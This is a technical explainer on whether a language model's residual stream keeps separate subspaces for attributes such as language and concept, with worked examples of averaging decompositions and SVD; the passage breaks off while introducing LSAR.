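# Separate subspaces for separate attributes in a language model's residual stream, and how to test for them with singular value decomposition

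## The residual stream and the idea that features are directions

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. As it processes a text, it holds its working state at each token in a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Under the subspace decomposition hypothesis, the space of all such lists divides into parts that each carry a different attribute of the text, such as its language or the concept a word expresses. A clean division would let researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks, read or change one attribute without disturbing the others. The hypothesis builds on the older and better-known linear representation hypothesis, under which a network encodes properties of its input as directions in such a space.

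### How a transformer builds up a vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up each token in a table that has one row per vocabulary entry. The row is the token's embedding, a list of $d$ numbers, and $d$ is the same throughout the model (4,096 in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2). At this point the list depends only on the token and perhaps its position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) compares it to a context-free definition. For example, "bank" starts with the same embedding whether the text is about money or rivers.

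The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two components, an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and neither component overwrites the list. Each computes a fresh list of $d$ numbers and adds it to the one already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

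where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is its value halfway through the layer, with the attention output already in the sum. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) If one applies it repeatedly, the activation at any layer turns out to be the embedding plus everything that earlier components have added. This picture of the residual stream as a shared channel goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

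An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel to carry information from one token to another. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for each token, all much shorter than $d$. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. A fourth matrix maps this average back to $d$ numbers, and the head adds the result to the current token's stream. This lets "bank" pick up the sense of a riverbank from "mud" and "fish" a few words earlier. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to make it longer, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (setting negative numbers to zero, for instance), and multiplies by another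 matrix to return to $d$ numbers. Barez and colleagues associate MLPs mostly with transforming features and recalling facts.

This design does not reserve particular coordinates of the residual stream for language, grammar or topic. The word's identity, its language, its role in the sentence and the model's current prediction of the next token all have to fit into the same few thousand numbers, except for any information that an attention head can copy from another token's stream when a later layer uses it.

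### Directions, subspaces and probes

The geometry in this report uses a few terms, illustrated here in three dimensions. A *vector* is an ordered list of numbers, such as (3, 4, 0), and can be pictured as an arrow from the origin. A vector's *direction* doesn't depend on its length, so (3, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0) have the same direction. A *subspace* is the set of all weighted sums of some chosen directions. For example, the weighted sums of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) form a plane containing every vector of the form (a, b, 0). The *dot product* of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Two vectors are *orthogonal*, or perpendicular, when their dot product is zero, as it is for (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), where the sum is 1 − 1 = 0. The *projection* of a vector onto a subspace is the nearest point in that subspace, so (3, 4, 7) projects onto the plane above at (3, 4, 0).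 The projection onto a single direction can be described by one number, the dot product with a vector of length one in that direction. For example, the projection of (3, 4, 7) along (0, 0, 1) is 7.

A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of an activation's entries plus a constant, $w \cdot h + b$, with the weights fitted to labelled examples. For example, a probe might be fitted to give positive values on French text and negative values on English text. If it also separates text that wasn't used in the fitting, then the activations carry the French–English distinction in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The result can depend on how the property is defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment on a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. Linear probes reached 99% accuracy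 when discs were labelled "mine" or "yours" according to whose turn it was, but only 62 to 75% when the same discs were labelled black or white. Taken alone, the lower accuracy would look like evidence for a nonlinear code. Lee and colleagues also stress that a successful probe shows only that information is present. Testing whether later layers use it requires an intervention on the activation.

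Researchers look for directions rather than individual entries of the vector because no single entry should have a special meaning. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the standard argument for this in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If we multiply every vector by an invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the weights that read the vector, the outputs stay the same even though the entries change. The argument does not fully hold in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that some entries do stand out, and tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates one entry at a time.

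The transformer's architecture already restricts each attention head to a subspace. A head in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 passes its output through 128 numbers, so whatever it adds to the residual stream must lie in a subspace of at most 128 dimensions, out of 4,096. *Talking Heads*, a 2024 paper, traced how two models suppress items in a context and found that early layers write features into small subspaces that later layers read, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2. The many heads in an attention layer could together fill the whole space, but Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces*, argue that these layers also write into a restricted part of it. None of this shows that separate attributes have separate subspaces, because a head's small subspace could carry a mixture of language and meaning.

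### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that features are directions is older than the transformer. In 2013 researchers working with word vectors from earlier networks noticed that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed close to "queen", as though gender were a fixed step in one direction. The pattern was less consistent than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on an early test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

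Elhage and colleagues gave the modern version its shape in 2022, and it usually has two parts. The first says that each feature has its own fixed direction $\phi_i$, where a feature is a single property of the input such as "in French" or "about a bridge". The second says that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of these directions,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

in which the weight $\alpha_i$ gives the strength of feature $i$ and nearly all the weights are zero for any given input. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) writes this sparsity into the definition: the number of nonzero weights must be far smaller than the number of features. An attribute such as language takes several values, each of which could have a feature of its own, so on this picture an attribute corresponds to a set of directions and hence to a subspace. The word "linear" covers only the step from features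 to activation. Deciding whether a text is about a bridge may take a very nonlinear computation.

Features are plausibly directions because a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in one step. A feature with a more complicated encoding would take several. People sometimes treat this argument as a proof because the residual stream is a sum. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note on a Columbia University site, explains why that fails. If a vector $v$ is added to the activation at one layer, every later component receives a different input and responds nonlinearly, so the final activation does not simply shift by $v$. Methods that assume linearity therefore need experimental support.

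In 2024 Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite activations as sparse sums of directions, to find a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz describe the feature as active for mentions of the bridge in different languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model said it was the bridge when asked about its physical form. This is good evidence for the hypothesis that features are directions, but only for one feature in one model. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples (some models place the days of the week around a circle). The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply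 that a failed case was not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues propose tying every claim to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset, which seems right and applies equally to claims about subspaces.

"Represented as a direction" also has more than one meaning. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) distinguishes three. It can mean that the differences between matched pairs such as king–queen and man–woman all lie along one line, that a linear probe can measure the feature, or that adding a vector can change it. These need not involve the same vector. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose the model adds (1, 0) for each unit of "cat" and (1, 1) for each unit of "happy". A text with strengths 2 and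 3 then has the activation (5, 3). Projecting onto the "cat" direction gives 5 instead of 2, but the probe (1, −1) gives exactly 2 because it is orthogonal to the "happy" direction. A linear probe can therefore separate the two features perfectly even though their directions are only 45 degrees apart. Anyone who compares subspaces has to say whether they come from the vectors a model adds or from the probes that read them.

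### Superposition

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, and a model that handles millions of people, places and idioms seems to need far more than 4,096. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a toy network that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

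This arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if all five vectors have length one, a feature at strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on the other two. Setting negative readings to zero removes the second error. Subtracting a small constant before that step also removes the first, but it shrinks the true reading, a drawback that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes. The scheme works because sparse features are rarely active together.

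The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with $d$, so it is much easier to fit many features with little interference in high dimensions than in two. Garg and colleagues showed that if there are $m$ features and at most $k$ are active at once, linear probes can read them from on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions. Their proof chooses directions so that any two overlap by less than $\epsilon/k$, which means that $k$ active features together cannot disturb a reading by more than $\epsilon$. They also proved that linear probes cannot manage with many fewer dimensions, whereas a nonlinear reader needs only about $k \log(m/k)$. The total number of features can therefore be enormous, but doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the number of dimensions that linear probes need.

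Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues point out that this can happen even when a network has no more features than neurons.

Superposition also complicates the idea of separate subspaces. If thousands of features overlap, the directions for languages might be scattered among the directions for concepts, with no separate subspace for either. However, features can share space with little interference when they rarely occur together, as with "in French" and "in German". A word normally has both a language and a meaning, so overlap between those two would cause interference nearly everywhere. This is some reason to expect training to keep them apart, but only measurement can show whether it does in real models.

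### Why the same text in several languages is a good test

Testing whether two attributes occupy different parts of the space requires varying each while holding the other fixed. This is hard with ordinary text because its attributes are correlated. Park and colleagues give the example of a corpus in which French text is disproportionately about men. A probe for French fitted to that corpus could partly detect maleness, and the directions for language and gender would then seem to overlap because of the correlation in the data.

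Translated words largely avoid the problem of correlated attributes. Park and colleagues use "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", which cover every combination of language and gender. They call two concepts causally separable when each can vary freely like this. The same approach works for a larger grid of activations, with one row per concept and one column per language. Every concept occurs equally often in every language, so concept and language are uncorrelated. Averaging across a row gives a vector for the concept in which differences between languages largely cancel, and averaging down a column does the same for the language. The grid can include dozens of languages and hundreds or thousands of concepts. An attribute with only two values gives a single difference vector, which spans a line at most, so finding a subspace with more dimensions requires more values.

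The control is imperfect because translations are rarely exact. A word that is one token in English may be four in Finnish, so the experimenter has to choose the position at which to record the activation. Language also correlates with script, so a direction that separates Russian from English may partly encode the Cyrillic alphabet. Still, few other pairs of attributes have so many ready-made combinations and such reliable labels.

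The linear representation hypothesis does not predict whether the residual stream has separate subspaces for separate attributes, such as language and concept. French, Finnish and Russian could each have a direction, and so could "king", "bridge" and "justice", whether the two sets of directions span separate subspaces or lie in the same one.

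## What it means for two attributes to have separate subspaces

Saying that language and concept have "separate" subspaces can mean several things. It can mean that linear probes can read both attributes, or that the two contribute to an activation by addition, with neither altering the other. It can mean that their subspaces share no direction, or that they are perpendicular. It can also mean that the model's later layers use one attribute in the same way whatever the value of the other. Discussions of separate subspaces often conflate these claims, although most of them do not follow from one another. Distinguishing them requires an exact way to divide an activation into a part for the concept and a part for the language.

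### Dividing an activation by averaging

Take the grid of translated words, with $p$ concepts as rows and $q$ languages as columns, and let $h_{ij}$ be the activation for concept $i$ in language $j$. The two-way decomposition writes it as

$$h_{ij} = m + u_i + v_j + r_{ij},$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $u_i$ the concept vector, $v_j$ the language vector and $r_{ij}$ the interaction. Averages give all four terms:

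$$m = \frac{1}{pq}\sum_{i,j} h_{ij}, \qquad u_i = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j} h_{ij} - m, \qquad v_j = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i} h_{ij} - m,$$

and the interaction is whatever remains, $r_{ij} = h_{ij} - m - u_i - v_j$.

The concept vectors therefore sum to zero, and so do the language vectors. Without that condition the division would be arbitrary, because one could add any vector to every $u_i$, subtract it from every $v_j$ and get the same activations. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) proves that the condition makes the division unique when there is no interaction. When there is interaction, the averages still give the closest additive approximation in the least-squares sense, whichever inner product is used to measure distance. Each vector has only a relative meaning. The vector for French represents how French differs from the average of the languages in the grid,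 so it changes if the experimenter adds Korean.

The interaction contains anything about a word that the separate effects of its concept and its language do not explain. Trager and colleagues, who worked with combinations of colours and objects, give the example of "green house", which can suggest a glass building for plants, a meaning that neither "green" nor "house" has in general.

A small example with three dimensions makes the terms concrete. Let the overall average be zero, and let "king", "bridge" and "justice" have the concept vectors (2, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0). These span the horizontal plane. In the orthogonal version of the example, French has the language vector (0, 0, 1) and Finnish has (0, 0, −1), so language runs straight up and down. In the tilted version the language vectors are (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0, −0.8). They have the same length as before but lean towards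 "king". Neither version has any interaction, so the activations are simple sums:

| | French, orthogonal | Finnish, orthogonal | French, tilted | Finnish, tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, −1) | (2.6, 0, 0.8) | (1.4, 0, −0.8) |
| bridge | (−1, 1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) | (−0.4, 1, 0.8) | (−1.6, 1, −0.8) |
| justice | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, −1, −1) | (−0.4, −1, 0.8) | (−1.6, −1, −0.8) |

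Averaging recovers the vectors from the activations alone, even in the tilted version. There, the two entries for "king" average to (2, 0, 0), and the three French entries average to (0.6, 0, 0.8). The tilt doesn't affect the French average because every concept occurs once in every language, so the concept vectors cancel out.

This protection requires a complete grid. Suppose the Finnish word for "king" is missing from the orthogonal version. The Finnish average becomes (−1, 0, −1), and the difference between French and Finnish becomes (1, 0, 2) instead of (0, 0, 2). The language difference now seems to point partly towards "king", but only because a word is missing.

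### Five claims about separateness

With these terms, the claims are as follows.

- *Linear readability*: linear probes recover the attribute's value from the activation. An attribute with several values needs one probe for each, and the highest score gives the answer.
- *Additivity*: the interaction is zero everywhere, so each activation is the overall average plus a concept vector plus a language vector.
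- *Disjointness*: the concept subspace, which consists of all weighted sums of the concept vectors, meets the language subspace only at the origin.
- *Orthogonality*: every vector in the concept subspace is perpendicular to every vector in the language subspace.
- *Independent use*: changing the part of an activation in one subspace changes only the behaviour that depends on that attribute.

Orthogonality implies disjointness, since a vector in both subspaces would be perpendicular to itself, and only the zero vector is. Additivity and disjointness together imply that both attributes are linearly readable, provided that no two concepts or languages have the same vector. This is because when two subspaces share no direction, there is only one way to write a vector as a sum of a part from each, and the rule that extracts each part is linear. In the tilted version, for example, the concept part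 of an activation $(x, y, z)$ is $(x - 0.75z,\; y,\; 0)$, which gives (2, 0, 0) for "king" in both languages. One can then find the nearest concept vector by computing a weighted sum plus a constant for each concept and comparing the results.

The other implications one might hope for fail.

Two attributes can both be readable without being additive. If "king" in French moves from (2, 0, 1) to (5, 0, 1) in the orthogonal version, the old probes still give the right answers, because the activation has only moved further into the region for "king". But the grid is no longer additive. Trager and colleagues show that a grid is additive only if changing one attribute produces the same step whatever the value of the other, and here the step from Finnish to French is (0, 0, 2) for "bridge" and "justice" but (3, 0, 2) for "king".

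Much stronger conditions on the probes can close this gap. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) assume that probes trained on some combinations of attributes work on all the others, and that the probes give the same probabilities whichever permitted selection of combinations they are trained on. For attributes with two values and probes trained by a standard method, they prove that the activations must then be additive, with perpendicular directions for different attributes. They describe the requirement of identical probabilities as an idealisation. The image models they tested were only partly additive, with nearly perpendicular directions. An ordinary probe that scores well on held-out text does not fully meet either condition.

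Two attributes can be additive without having disjoint subspaces. If the three concept vectors stay the same but the language vectors are (0, 1, 0) for French and (0, −1, 0) for Finnish, both attributes lie in the same plane. They still don't interact, but "bridge" in Finnish and "justice" in French now have the same activation, (−1, 0, 0), so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart. Removing either attribute also damages the other. Setting the second coordinate to zero removes language, but it also moves "bridge" and "justice" to (−1, 0, 0) in both languages. Removing the concept plane sets every activation to zero.

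The two subspaces can also overlap when a grid is additive and both attributes are perfectly readable. For example, a grid could have concept vectors (1, 1, 0), (0, −2, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) and language vectors (0, 1, 1), (0, −2, 0) and (0, 1, −1). The first coordinate of the sum identifies the concept and the third identifies the language, but the two subspaces share the second axis. Each subspace is a plane, and two disjoint planes would span four dimensions. These vectors span only three, so the planes must overlap. Trager and colleagues connect this count to the general case, where an additive grid whose vectors span as many dimensions as possible has a disjoint subspace for each attribute.

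The concept and language subspaces can be orthogonal even when the two attributes don't combine additively, or when a linear probe can't read one of them. This is because the subspaces are computed from averages, which are unaffected by any interaction that averages to zero. Suppose that the third coordinate is 2 in French and −2 in Finnish for "bridge" and "justice", but −1 in French and 1 in Finnish for "king", with the other coordinates unchanged. The French average is still (0, 0, 1) and the average for "king" is still (2, 0, 0), so the two subspaces are still orthogonal. But no linear probe can now read the language. The point (1, 0, 0) is a weighted average of the three French activations and also of the three Finnish ones, so a probe that was positive on all the French activations and negative on all the Finnish ones would have to be both positive and negative at that point.

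Finally, disjoint subspaces need not be orthogonal. In the tilted version, the language line makes an angle of about 53 degrees with the concept plane, but a reader who knows the tilt can still extract both attributes exactly. A change of coordinates that replaces $x$ by $x - 0.75z$ and $z$ by $1.25z$ turns every tilted activation into the corresponding orthogonal one. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that invertible changes of this kind preserve the dimensions of subspaces and how they intersect, but not angles. These changes also preserve additivity and linear readability. Orthogonality therefore depends on how angles are measured as well as on the activations. A claim of orthogonality needs a justification for that choice of measurement, which the other geometric claims do not need.

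### Independent use

The arrangement of activations doesn't determine how later layers use them. In the orthogonal version, suppose that a later neuron is meant to detect "king" by firing when $x + z$ exceeds 2. The sum is 3 for "king" in French and 1 for "king" in Finnish, so the neuron detects "king" only in French. The subspaces are perpendicular, but changing the language still changes a response that should depend only on the concept.

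A later layer can also read two attributes separately when their subspaces are not perpendicular. In the tilted version, it could read the concept from $x - 0.75z$ and $y$ and the language from $z$. Swapping French for Finnish would then leave its reading of the concept unchanged. Park and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the last step of a language model, where the activation determines the probabilities of the next token. Adding a vector changes one attribute of the output and no others when the vector is orthogonal to the directions from which the model reads the other attributes. The vectors for the two attributes need not be perpendicular to each other, as with "cat" and "happy" earlier.

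A model can use two attributes independently even if it doesn't encode them linearly. For example, an MLP could determine a text's language from the absolute value of a coordinate, with French texts at 2 or −2 and English texts at 0. Language would have its own axis, but a linear probe could not separate French from English.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) illustrates independent use with an intervention experiment on a network that handles both motion and colour. When the researchers removed the motion subspace, performance fell to 0.51 on the motion task but was 0.84 on the colour task. When they removed the directions outside both subspaces, performance was 0.72 on each task, so the selective damage was not simply a result of deleting part of an activation.

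### Why variance shares are not evidence of orthogonality

A common way to report the two-way decomposition is to give each part's share of the total variance. The shares add up to 100% because in a balanced grid, where every combination occurs equally often,

$$\sum_{i,j}\lVert h_{ij}-m\rVert^2 \;=\; q\sum_i \lVert u_i\rVert^2 \;+\; p\sum_j \lVert v_j\rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_{i,j}\lVert r_{ij}\rVert^2 .$$

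This resembles Pythagoras' theorem, but the example shows that it also holds when the concept and language subspaces are not perpendicular. In the orthogonal version, the concept term is 2 × (4 + 2 + 2) = 16, the language term is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 and the interaction is zero, so concepts account for 73% of the variance and languages for 27%. In the tilted version, the squared lengths of the six activations are 7.4, 2.6, 1.8, 4.2, 1.8 and 4.2. They again sum to 22, and the shares are again 73% and 27%.

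The tilt does affect individual activations. "King" in French has a squared length of 7.4 instead of 5, because its concept and language vectors point partly the same way, which adds $2\,u \cdot v = 2.4$. In Finnish they point partly in opposite directions, which subtracts 2.4. Such terms cancel over the whole grid, since

$$\sum_{i,j} u_i \cdot v_j = \Big(\sum_i u_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_j v_j\Big) = 0,$$

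and both sums on the right are zero however the subspaces lie. The terms that involve the interaction vanish for a similar reason. Even the version with language and concept in one plane, where two words have the same activation, gives 73%, 27% and zero.

Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, applied this formula to a translation model with 101 concepts in 135 languages and described the averages as "orthogonal least-squares estimators". The phrase is correct and standard in the analysis of variance, but "orthogonal" here refers to the cancellation over the grid, not to an angle in activation space. The shares measure how large each part is and how far the grid is from additive. An additive grid of this size would place all 13,635 activations within 234 of the 1,024 available dimensions around their average (100 for concepts and 134 for languages), but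 the model's actual grid has a sizeable interaction.

A method can also make subspaces orthogonal by construction. *DePass* (2025) divides activations into a language subspace, found with a classifier, and a semantic subspace, which is everything perpendicular to it. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) finds one subspace, removes it, and finds the next in what is left, which gives four strictly orthogonal parts. Both are reasonable ways to organise an activation, but they would produce perpendicular subspaces for any model. The order of removal determines which attribute keeps the part they share. In the tilted version, removing the concept plane first leaves a language vector of (0, 0, 0.8) for French, which is perpendicular to the concepts but has lost 36% of its squared length. Removing the language direction first leaves the language vector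 unchanged and shortens the concept vector for "king" from 2 to 1.6.

Neuroscientists met the same problem in recordings from many neurons at once. In *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) used averages to split the activity into parts for the stimulus, the animal's decision and their interaction. They then looked for directions in each part separately, so the directions for stimulus and decision need not be perpendicular. They also allowed one set of directions for reading an attribute and another for reconstructing the activity, as the tilted version requires. Some users of the method restore orthogonality afterwards. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* subtracts the projection of one component from two others because the method does not guarantee a right angle. The subtraction itself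 produces the right angle, so that angle is not a finding about the neural activity.

### The linear subspace hypothesis

The idea that an attribute has a subspace predates work on the residual stream. It goes back to *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), in which Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes from a popular set of word vectors. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and computed the difference between the two vectors in each pair. The differences were not parallel, partly because words like "man" have other uses, but a single direction accounted for most of their variance. The researchers treated this direction as the gender subspace and removed it from the vectors of words that should be gender-neutral.

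Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, observed that this procedure rests on an unstated assumption, which they named the linear subspace hypothesis. They tested it by generalising the procedure so that it could also capture gender in nonlinear ways. None of five nonlinear variants did noticeably better than the original. This is some evidence that linearity did not limit the procedure, but it does not show that the procedure removed all gender bias. Other researchers had already found that some bias remained in the word vectors after the linear treatment.

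The wording of the hypothesis has become stronger over time. In 2016 the claim was that one direction "largely captures" gender. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) has a subspace that "(fully) contains" the information about gender bias, and Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, define the hypothesis as the claim that a linear subspace contains all of the information about a concept. (Their "concepts" are attributes such as whether a verb is singular or plural.)

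Separate subspaces require that each one contain all the information the activations carry about its own attribute and none about the other. Even in this strong form, the linear subspace hypothesis does not imply that such subspaces exist. The whole activation space satisfies the definition trivially, because it contains all the information about every attribute. A small subspace can also contain information about more than one attribute. If language and concept lie in one plane, for example, that plane contains all the information the activations carry about both. The linear subspace hypothesis is then true of both attributes, but the subspace decomposition hypothesis is false.

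Guerner and colleagues turn these two requirements into four measurements. Two check that the subspace holds everything about the attribute. *Erasure* is complete if removing the subspace leaves no information about the attribute, and *encapsulation* is complete if the part of the activation inside the subspace is as informative about the attribute as the full activation. The other two concern all other information. *Containment* means that the part inside the subspace gives no further information about the next word once the attribute's value is known. *Stability* means that the part outside the subspace keeps all the other information about the next word.

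Correlated attributes complicate the measurement. Guerner and colleagues imagine a model that uses the verb "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Suppose that one direction encodes the number and a perpendicular one encodes the verb. Removing the number direction is the right operation, but the number can still be inferred from the verb, so all 0.88 bits of information about number remain. Erasing them would require deleting the verb as well. To avoid this problem, they combine the part of one activation that lies inside the subspace with the part of another, independently chosen activation that lies outside it, and then measure the information.

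They then tested subspaces found by LEACE, a leading method for linear erasure, in GPT-2 and Llama 2. On a scale where 1 is ideal, the single direction for verb number in the large version of GPT-2 scored 0.78 for erasure, 0.52 for encapsulation, 0.87 for containment and 1.00 for stability. That direction holds little besides number, and removing it does almost no damage to the other information, but it carries only about half of the information about number. Across all the attributes and models tested, erasure averaged 0.64 and encapsulation 0.50. The strong form of the hypothesis claims that a subspace contains all the information about its attribute, and these subspaces do not. Guerner and colleagues could not determine whether the models encode part of the information nonlinearly or whether LEACE, which does not correct for correlations, had found slightly wrong directions.

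## Finding the subspace of one attribute with SVD

In principle, the concept vectors determine the concept subspace. But in real data every average contains some noise, so a thousand concept vectors will almost always span 999 dimensions, even if only fifty carry real differences between concepts. Singular value decomposition (SVD) ranks the directions by how much the concept vectors vary along them, so an experimenter can keep the top ones and drop the rest.

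### The procedure

1. Choose a layer and a token position, such as the last token of a prompt.
2. Collect parallel inputs, with every concept in every language, and record the activation for each.
3. Compute the overall average, the concept vectors and the language vectors.
4. Stack the concept vectors as the rows of one matrix and the language vectors as the rows of another.
5. Centre each matrix by subtracting its average row from every row.
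6. Apply SVD to each matrix separately.
7. Read the singular values and choose a rank $r$, which is the number of directions to keep.
8. Project activations onto the subspace that those directions span, or subtract that projection to remove the attribute.

The choice of token position can matter a lot. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) compared activations just before and just after the marker that opens the reasoning of GLM-Z1, a nine-billion-parameter model. Their average cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way) was only 0.645. Step 5 changes nothing if the vectors come from a complete grid, because they already sum to zero, but it matters when someone starts from raw averages or later drops some of the concepts.

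For $p$ concepts in $d$ dimensions, SVD writes the $p \times d$ matrix $C$ of concept vectors as

$$C = A\,S\,B^\top .$$

The columns $b_1, b_2, \dots$ of $B$ are perpendicular directions of length one in activation space. The matrix $S$ has the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The columns of $A$ give the position of each concept along each direction, up to the scale set by the singular value. (Textbooks write $U\Sigma V^\top$, but $u$ and $v$ already stand for concept and language vectors here.)

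The squared singular values add up to the total squared length of the rows, so direction $k$ accounts for a share $s_k^2 / \sum_l s_l^2$ of that total. Of all $r$-dimensional subspaces, the one spanned by the first $r$ directions has the smallest sum of squared distances from the rows, and this sum equals the sum of the remaining squared singular values. On a centred matrix, this is the same calculation as principal component analysis (PCA).

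If the matrix $B_r$ contains the first $r$ columns of $B$, the projection of an activation $h$ onto the subspace is $B_r B_r^\top h$, and removing the attribute leaves $h - B_r B_r^\top h$. The subspaces for concepts and languages come from separate SVDs, which don't force them to be perpendicular, so the angle between them is an empirical result.

### The three concepts again

In the example from the previous section, "king", "bridge" and "justice" have the concept vectors (2, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), so

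$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 1 & 0\\ -1 & -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^\top C = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 2 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular directions are the eigenvectors of $C^\top C$, and the squared singular values are its eigenvalues. Here $C^\top C$ is diagonal, so we can read them off. The first direction is (1, 0, 0), with a singular value of $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$, and the second is (0, 1, 0), with $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The third singular value is zero, so the concepts lie in a plane. The squared singular values add up to 8, the total squared length of the three vectors, so the first direction accounts for 75% of it and the second for 25%.

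The first direction separates "king" from the other two, and the second separates "bridge" from "justice". If we kept only the first, we would retain three quarters of the squared total, but "bridge" and "justice" would both project to (−1, 0, 0) and become indistinguishable. A direction with a small share of the total can be the only one that separates two words, so the shares alone do not show which directions are safe to drop.

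The language matrix has only two rows, and one is the negative of the other, so they span a single direction. That direction is (0, 0, 1) in the orthogonal version of the example and (0.6, 0, 0.8) in the tilted version, and its singular value is $\sqrt{2}$ in both. The previous section showed that removing this direction in the tilted version also shortens the concept vector for "king".

### Averages of several languages, or all the tokens of one

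SVD finds the directions in which the rows of its matrix vary, so "language subspace" can mean two different things depending on what the rows are. If we centre the three French activations in the orthogonal version on their average, (0, 0, 1), the rows become the three concept vectors. SVD then returns the horizontal plane, which describes how words differ within French. If we use the French and Finnish averages as rows instead, SVD returns the vertical axis, which describes how French differs from Finnish. The two subspaces have no direction in common in this example.

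*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) analyzes five languages separately. For each language, it records LLaMA3-8B's last-token activations on 1,000 sentences and counts how many directions account for 95% of their squared total. The count is fairly low in the first and last layers, especially for Japanese and Korean, and higher in the middle. This count measures how much sentences vary within a language, such as Japanese, but does not locate the difference between Japanese and English. A similar analysis in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) gives subspaces with a median of 335 out of 768 dimensions, far more than would be expected if they contained only the language's identity.

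Confusing the two can lead a method to remove the wrong directions. LIR, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2021, tries to remove the language by removing the largest directions of variation within each language. In the orthogonal version, with centred data, it would remove the concepts and leave the language untouched. Real activations are less clear-cut, but data from a single language are still not enough to tell which of its directions other languages share.

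The same choice arises for concepts. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) takes one centred vector for each possible answer to a task, stacks these vectors separately for each of two languages, and keeps the first eight directions from each SVD. This gives one answer subspace per language, whereas averaging over languages first gives a single concept subspace. Separate subspaces let us check whether the model uses the same directions for both languages. The single subspace is less noisy but can hide differences between the languages.

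### LSAR

The standard method for finding a language subspace is LSAR, from *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). It was developed because models of the time tended to group sentences by language, which made it hard to find a sentence's translation by looking for the nearest vector. LSAR assumes that each sentence vector $e$ is the sum of a language-specific part and a language-neutral part, and is designed to remove the language-specific part.

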